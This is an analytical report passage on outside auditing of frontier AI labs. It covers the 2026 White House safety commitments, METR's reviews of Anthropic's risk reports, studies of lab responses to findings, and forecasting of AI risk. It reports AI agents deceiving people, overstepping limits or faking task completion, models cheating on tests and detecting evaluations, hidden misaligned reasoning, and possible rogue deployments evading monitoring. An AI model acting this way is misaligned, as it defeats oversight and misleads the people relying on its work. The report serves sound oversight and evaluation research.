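In September 2026, chief executives of AI companies called for labs to embed outside evaluators. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

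The document runs to fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
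2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls and monitoring are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The fourth commitment improves on an arrangement in which outside findings go only to the executives who want to release the model. The third commitment is limited in scope. If a lab designs a monitor to catch 90 percent of a model's attempts to break into other systems, an auditor who finds that it catches 90 percent can report that it operates as intended. An internal risk assessment has to decide whether the other 10 percent is an acceptable risk, but the auditor does not have to address that question.

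The quoted commitments also leave out most of what made auditors honest in Gujarat. They don't cover who pays the auditor, how much the auditor may see, whether the public learns the result or whether anyone rechecks the work. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) called the independent assessments a loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her question is fair, although her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

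Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing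 their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The board committees could also hold their first meetings with no audit findings to discuss. By February, outsiders should be able to tell whether each company has named an auditor, and the choice will show something about what the company wants from an audit. An accounting firm would be well placed to test whether staff follow procedures, while an organization that studies dangerous model behavior could do more to question the company's judgment of risk.

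### Access by consent

In an October 2026 Just Security article, Aswad criticized the labs' approach because outsiders get access only if the company consents. Most of the arrangements described here are open to that objection. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside testing, and the six companies will hire their own auditors.

The need for a company's consent to outside review matters most when a reviewer has found something serious, because the company can then offer less access for the next report without breaking a promise. The labs most willing to admit outsiders may also be the ones with the least to hide. If so, good results from those labs would make the industry look safer than it is.

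The companies also have reasonable arguments for their position. Anthropic points out in its policy that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like these, and calls its own approach an experiment. A law that required today's methods could lead to years of audits that measure the wrong things, and Anthropic has had to revise its own research threshold twice since February. Risk reports contain details of security and training that could help a thief or a rival, so a lab has legitimate reasons to care who reads them. Labs have also sometimes voluntarily given more access than the law requires. For example, Anthropic let METR work inside the company, which no American statute required.

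These are good reasons to be flexible about methods and careful about who gets clearance, but weaker reasons to let the company refuse access. The Pentagon's cost estimators have a right to see classified and proprietary records, and they are also bound by the confidentiality rules. Anthropic does not defend consent as a permanent arrangement. In its policy, it argues that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. It also argues that no company can hold itself to the strictest standards alone while its rivals move ahead, which supports a legal right of access that applies to all of them.

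## What have outside reviews of AI labs' risk assessments found, and what changed?

Outside reviewers have found errors in Anthropic's risk reports, and the company has corrected some of them. Since 2025, METR has disputed parts of the reports' reasoning while usually agreeing that the risk was low. There is much less public evidence that outside findings change how labs build or release their models. Researchers who looked for company responses to 179 serious findings found a specific public fix for only 25.

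### A question about training

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that later led to a catastrophe. METR examined that assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic let a small METR team read the full report, the draft of an internal review and samples from its tests, and question staff in a shared chat channel.

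METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's analysis depended on. Some concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning will then look innocent whatever the model does. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

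Anthropic found this error by checking its work after a question from METR, which could not have found it in the finished report. This method works only if the company answers honestly. METR planned to compare the checklist with what employees said in private interviews, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

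METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims by something like instinct, without writing anything suspicious, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought a model with such limited abilities was unlikely to behave this way.

### The second review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted Anthropic's risk rating of "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could tell when it was being tested, and also pointed to its past misbehavior. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though METR had not checked the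 two models in the same way.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections. In one answer, the company disclosed that its experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR a little less worried about that ability but a little more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

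METR carried out its third review, of a section on automated research, under similar terms.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under review | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Time from start to final version | Ten weeks | Three weeks | Seven weeks |
| Nonpublic material | Full report, internal review, test samples, written and spoken answers | Full report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of internal monitoring |
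| Anthropic's redactions to its own report | A few technical details, which METR found reasonable | Five passages; METR thought part of one could be public | None for METR to assess |
| Anthropic's control over METR's review | Could check it for confidential information | Could veto it | Could veto it |
| METR's list of issues after Anthropic's revisions | 12, down from 23 | Eight fewer | Two fewer, in anticipation |
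| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |

Anthropic did not use its veto on these reviews. A veto is hard to detect from outside, but Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one was never published. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and said none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail.

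The shrinking lists of issues show that Anthropic took the criticism seriously. But the eight issues METR dropped in March all concerned the written argument, such as steps Anthropic had not explained, and resolving them required no change to the model or its safeguards. METR also recommended practical changes, including automatic monitoring of nearly all use of Anthropic's coding agent.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

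In May 2026 METR published its most critical review of the three. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes this argument apart. It went roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
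2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and can serve as an early indicator for other fields.
4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to rule anything out, so the first step rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

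One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was 15 people who thought the model probably did not meet the threshold and one who had given no usable answer.

The survey's design matters more than the single miscounted answer. The lowest probability on offer was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 2 percent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45 percent, so even 16 sincere answers in that box would not have shown that the chance was very low.

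Anthropic also told participants at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. The table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards low answers. METR was also skeptical that employees could judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its randomized trials with software developers.

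The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers. METR had only summaries of the conversations and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But selective rechecking skews a survey even if nobody applies pressure. If two people had misread the question in opposite directions, Anthropic would have corrected only the answer that made the model look too capable.

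METR also found gaps later in the argument. A model does not have to automate all AI research to be dangerous. If AI did the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this order was probably right but wanted evidence.

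METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR still agreed with it because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and the model had been in public use for months without a credible account of it automating any risky field of science.

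METR finished two versions of the review on April 27. One, which METR recommends to readers, assesses the report as Anthropic wrote it. The other takes into account the corrections METR expected, so it drops the complaint about the missing answer but keeps the criticism of the answer options, the wording and the reasoning. Anthropic could correct the count by editing a sentence, but it would have had to rerun the survey to fix its flaws.

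### Right conclusion, weak argument

A reviewer's objection to an argument matters even if the reviewer accepts the conclusion, because the company is likely to use a similar argument for its next model. If employees can't give an answer between 0 and 50 percent, the survey can produce the same reassuring result for a harmless model and for one with a 40 percent chance of meeting the threshold.

But a correction like this is easy to overlook. Anthropic can truthfully say that an outside reviewer agreed with its rating, and anyone who later checks only whether the ratings were right will give the company and the reviewer the same score. To reward good arguments, a scorer would also have to record whether each reason held up.

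The agreement also came too late to help with the decision to release Opus 4.6. Months of uneventful public use are legitimate evidence about the model, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence at the time, and it can't justify the release because the public had to bear the risk to produce it. In March, too, METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Each of the three reviews came after Anthropic had released the model it covered, so none could have delayed that release.

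The quiet months are also better evidence that Opus 4.6 can't automate a whole field of science than that its sabotage risk was rated correctly. If it could automate a field, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. A few months would almost certainly pass without sabotage even if the risk, though small, were higher than the rating implies.

By the time METR finished its May review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered. So the review was mainly useful as advice for the next report. METR suggested surveying more people, adding an answer option such as "<1% chance", using neutral wording, and tracking early signs of faster AI progress, such as how efficiently a company's algorithms use computing power.

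### One assessment of four companies

That same month, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to the most capable models it was using internally between mid-February and mid-March, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

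METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it withstand a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The evidence on agents' motives was mixed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

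The assessment covers companies at a point in time, whereas most reviews cover one model at its release. METR considers assessing companies periodically a much more promising way to assess misalignment. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a model that sabotages research could do damage in that time. A periodic assessment also doesn't have to meet a launch deadline.

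METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve, though they received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication. This gave METR more independence than it had in its reviews earlier that year, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

In return, METR let any company withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before the company approved the release of its information. This creates a selection problem, because if a company had withdrawn over embarrassing early results, readers would have seen a report on the remaining companies without knowing that one had left. Companies could also redact or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to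 its conclusions.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced the project's design and some of its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and omitting a weak claim is often good practice. But its account is direct evidence that the need for future access can make even an unpaid reviewer cautious.

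### A dispute over a threshold

By the autumn METR had much closer access to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR had said in its spring reviews that it wanted this arrangement. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

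With this closer access, METR reviewed in November what Anthropic's August report said about automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This disagreement was more consequential than the one in the spring, when METR had disputed how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

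METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows why the matter is hard to settle. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of this figure.

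Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Using Anthropic's own version of a broad capability index, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, just below that threshold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

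In its November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reading is reasonable if one takes the central estimate at face value, but the range is 1.3 to 3, so the published evidence better supports the claim that Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold than the claim that it has crossed it.

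Outsiders can do little to resolve the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason because faster progress elsewhere could add to the risk. Even full publication might not have settled the dispute, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain.

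The answer affects the company's obligations because outside review is required when two conditions are both met, and crossing the threshold is one of them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report anyway but had not done so when the report came out. The public therefore seems to have learned of METR's doubts because Anthropic chose to invite a reviewer who might disagree.

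### Findings without a public fix

METR's reviews record how one company revised its reports. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Casper, Singh and colleagues, covers more broadly what companies did about outside findings. It uses 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

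Most of these findings did not call for a company to fix anything specific. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they came from tests or other observations of an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard as the developers' own frameworks define it. Of the findings the researchers examined, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk.

They found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding.

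This definition is strict, so the study can't show that companies ignored 86 percent of serious findings. A lab counted as not responding if it fixed a problem quietly, or if it announced the fix without saying who had found the problem. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14. Companies sometimes have good reasons for silence, since describing a fix can help attackers find what it missed. Some findings may also have been false alarms that needed no fix, and companies had only a few months to respond to the latest ones before the study came out in November.

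The definition also excludes the kind of change that METR's reviews mostly produced. Anthropic's correction to its statement about training pressure made its risk report more accurate, but it doesn't count as a mitigation. Outside reviewers might score better in a study that counted corrections to risk assessments.

Even so, outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a problem that reviewers found or ignored it, which is a serious gap. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated publicly after the Lewis report which parts of its reactor study it no longer supported. The Pentagon's record is less encouraging because its officials seldom funded the independent estimates in full, but researchers could at least compare many of them with the budgets.

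Governments did little in response to the findings. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, like those in food, medicine, energy, transport and finance.

Labs sometimes change course publicly when something goes wrong. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents with misaligned models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for success at tasks, to improve safety. That is a larger step than any revision METR obtained to a risk report, and the companies took it in response to models misbehaving, after they had already judged the risk acceptable.

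## What could an independent estimate of AI risk measure?

METR and Anthropic disagreed about the pace of AI research, which can be measured. A lab's judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely is much harder to check by measurement. An independent office could make its own estimate of that chance, but decades later we might still not know whose estimate was better. The office could build a record on smaller questions that can be answered, such as how often a safeguard fails. That record could be good evidence that a lab is too optimistic, but only weak evidence that the office is right about catastrophe.

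### Ten quiet years

CAPE, the Pentagon's cost office, estimates a defined quantity (dollars), can learn from past programs, and can check its estimates against the final cost. An office estimating the risk of AI catastrophe would have only the quantity, and only once someone had defined it, for instance as the chance of an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. There are no past cases to learn from, and in nearly every year no catastrophe will happen, so outcomes will rarely show whether an estimate was wrong.

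A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a low risk estimate is right. Suppose a lab puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and an independent office puts it at 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99 percent (0.999^10) if the lab is right and 90 percent (0.99^10) if the office is right. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the office's figure a 48 percent chance of being right after those ten years. It would take about 330 years without a disaster to make the lab's figure 20 times as likely as the office's, and the models would be very different long before then.

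*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes pricing hypothetical AI disasters, as the US government requires insurers to do for terrorist attacks. This would help estimate the size of the loss but not its probability. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected yearly loss is $1 billion at the lab's estimate of 0.1% a year and $10 billion at the office's estimate of 1%.

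### Questions that get answers

An office can forecast when a model will pass a defined test. For example, METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's time. In spring 2026, the median AI expert on a standing panel gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median superforecaster (superforecasters have outstanding records at predicting world events) gave even odds for 2028.

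The test result also has to be informative about the risk. METR (2025) reports that if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development at 20.5 percent, and the median superforecaster at 18 percent. Neither group would change its estimate much if AI beat humans at day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. An office would therefore do better to forecast the result of the month-long test.

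Safeguard failures happen much more often than disasters. If a lab claims that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous requests, about 300 tests without a miss would support the claim. A filter that missed 1 in 100 would pass all 300 tests only 5 percent of the time. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests. These figures assume that the tests resemble real attacks, but attackers look for requests that testers didn't think of.

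Forecasts of incidents take longer to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the same panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event does happen by then, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the first one happens by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031.

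Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked every year. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. But the total does not separate crimes that used AI from those that didn't, so a high figure might only reflect more fraud without AI.

The easiest question to score is probably whether a company adopts a promised safety measure on time. An office could now publish the probability that each company that signed the White House commitments will hire an auditor by the December deadline. It would also have to ask whether measures work once they are in place. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, were off for contractors for eleven months.

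The wording of a question can decide how a forecast is scored. The panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so the question stayed open even though a government had stepped in.

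### An invented contest

In a hypothetical example, a lab and an independent office both estimate the chance that each of 50 safeguards will fail within three months. The lab estimates 5 percent for every safeguard, the office estimates 20 percent, and eight fail.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and no failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

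- Lab: (8 × 0.95² + 42 × 0.05²) / 50 = 0.147
- Office: (8 × 0.80² + 42 × 0.20²) / 50 = 0.136

The office wins, but narrowly. With six failures instead of eight, the lab would have won by 0.111 to 0.112.

The small difference between the Brier scores understates how wrong the lab was. Its forecasts implied two or three failures. If failures were independent, a true failure rate of 5 percent would have produced eight or more with a probability of about 1 in 300, while a rate of 20 percent would have produced eight or fewer about 31 percent of the time. The scores are close because much of any Brier score comes from not knowing which safeguards will fail. Even someone who knew that 16 percent would fail, but not which ones, would have scored 0.134.

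The office also gave every safeguard the same chance of failing, so its estimates didn't show which ones were more likely to fail. A mechanical uplift like Britain's for transport projects could have done as well. A different forecaster might give ten safeguards a 60 percent chance of failing and the other 40 a 5 percent chance. If six of the ten and two of the 40 then fail, that forecaster scores 0.086. Scoring that well would take real knowledge of the safeguards.

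Correct forecasts count as separate successes only if the events are independent. If one software flaw caused all eight failures, the office has been right about one event, not eight. Some contests also don't show which side forecasts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 percent of the time.

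### From small questions to catastrophe

In the example, the lab gave its safeguards a 5 percent chance of failing, but they failed 16 percent of the time, about three times as often. Tripling the lab's estimate of catastrophe as well would make sense if the same problem, such as managers who discourage bad news, had distorted both estimates, but little sense if the lab had simply misunderstood one type of filter.

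So the record is a reason to distrust the lab's reassurance, but it gives much less support to the office's own figure for catastrophe. Scoring that figure wouldn't help either. After 50 cases without a catastrophe, a forecaster who had said 1 in 100 each time would have a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who had said 1 in 1,000 would have 0.000001, both of which look excellent.

The best direct evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to long-run risks is discouraging. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how high a risk people saw in the long run, so we can't use it to judge whether the higher or lower risk estimates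 are right. Many of the 38 questions were about energy, weapons or other slow-moving subjects, though, and a record of forecasts about AI safeguards might be more informative.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of human-level AI. Someone who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be badly calibrated on a vague question about the distant future. Nobody has data showing how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

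### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI later achieved on four mathematics and language tests, and experts gave 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

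Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the formula. An independent office should publish the formula's forecast beside its own, because the office adds little if its forecasts are no more accurate.

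The research group Epoch AI looked at how well 421 people had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year earlier. Most were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
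| Score on Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy risk level to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | 40% chance | Category removed |
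| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well but were less accurate about the consequences. On the three risk-level questions with known outcomes, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Their largest error was on weapons of mass destruction, where many had not expected models to give meaningful help to people without expertise.

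Forecasts about the fourth risk level, for persuasion, became impossible to score because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Even the three "yes" answers are OpenAI's own judgments, so a forecaster who matched them predicted the company's conclusions, which may not reflect how dangerous the models were.

Forecasts made in 2025 went out of date even faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first answers from the standing panel, which then had 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030 and gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath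 by September 2026 and seems to have solved one of the seven problems that month. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters that summer still gave a 5 percent chance of this happening in 2026.

Todd finds that company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too optimistic about speed. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. In this informal comparison, Todd chose which forecasts to include, and they cover a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress looks accurate. There is less evidence about ordinary lab staff, whose forecasts labs seldom publish.

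Still, the result complicates the case for independent challenge. In every case discussed so far, the danger was that insiders would be more optimistic than outsiders. But outsiders are the ones who have underestimated how fast AI would progress, so a challenge office staffed by them could make a lab's risk assessment less cautious. Access to what the company's leaders see, including unreleased models, would probably help the office more than hiring better forecasters.

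### How far apart are experts on catastrophe?

The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares this with the 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades that it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10 percent or more (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

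These insiders are more pessimistic than the panel, so it is too simple to describe labs as optimistic. But a company can believe that AI in general is very dangerous and still believe that its own current model is safe. An outsider most needs to check the second belief, because it lets the company release the model.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be about 85 percent or more. The panel's answers imply only about a 16 percent chance of a harm event at the same financial threshold by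 2031. The risks overlap and the questions differ, but an office that cited either number without its definition could use it to support very different conclusions.

Some warnings are too vague to score. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He may be right, but he gave no percentage or date, so nobody could show that he was wrong.

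Discussion has not closed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did little to change each other's views, even though they had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments. In a smaller exercise in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the two groups gave 40 and 30 percent. They seem to disagree much more about how soon and how completely things could go wrong than about whether AI is dangerous.

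The panel's low estimates also depend partly on how fast it expects AI to improve. The median expert gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5 percent if progress is rapid by 2030. Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, so by their own reasoning their overall estimate of 2 percent is probably too low. Although an office can't score the catastrophe forecast, it can score the progress forecast that the estimate partly depends on.

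Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has published a standing outside estimate based on forecasts by four leading AI models. The median forecast is a 0.47 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for 2050. The estimate is easy to update, but all four models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose risks they are estimating. A lab also needs to know how the risk would change if it released a particular model, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

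### A shared record

CAPE holds contractors' actual costs, so it can tell a military service when its cost estimate assumes too steep a learning curve. An AI office would need a comparable record of forecasts and incidents from all the labs.

For each forecast, the record should hold the exact question, the date, the probability, the rule for deciding the answer and what the forecaster knew at the time. If a lab later changes a risk category, the record should keep the old question under the old definition. Otherwise labs can erase awkward forecasts, even unintentionally.

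An incident report should describe what the model did, what stopped it, how the company found out and how much people were using the model. If incidents rise from four to eight while hours of use grow fourfold, the rate per hour has halved. Recorded incidents may also rise only because the company has started monitoring more closely, so the report has to include any changes in monitoring.

Pooling incident counts across labs makes estimates more precise because each lab has few serious incidents. If one lab has three in a quarter, its true quarterly average could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 8.8. If five similar labs have 15 between them, the plausible range per lab narrows to about 1.7 to 4.9. The real gain would be smaller because labs differ in their models and customers.

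An independent estimate could start by measuring the serious incidents that state laws require developers to report, but these leave out the near misses that nuclear regulators learned to analyze. Publishing full reports could help attackers or competitors. CAPE avoids this problem by keeping contractors' data confidential, and an AI office could do the same while publishing counts and scores.

### Models that recognize a test

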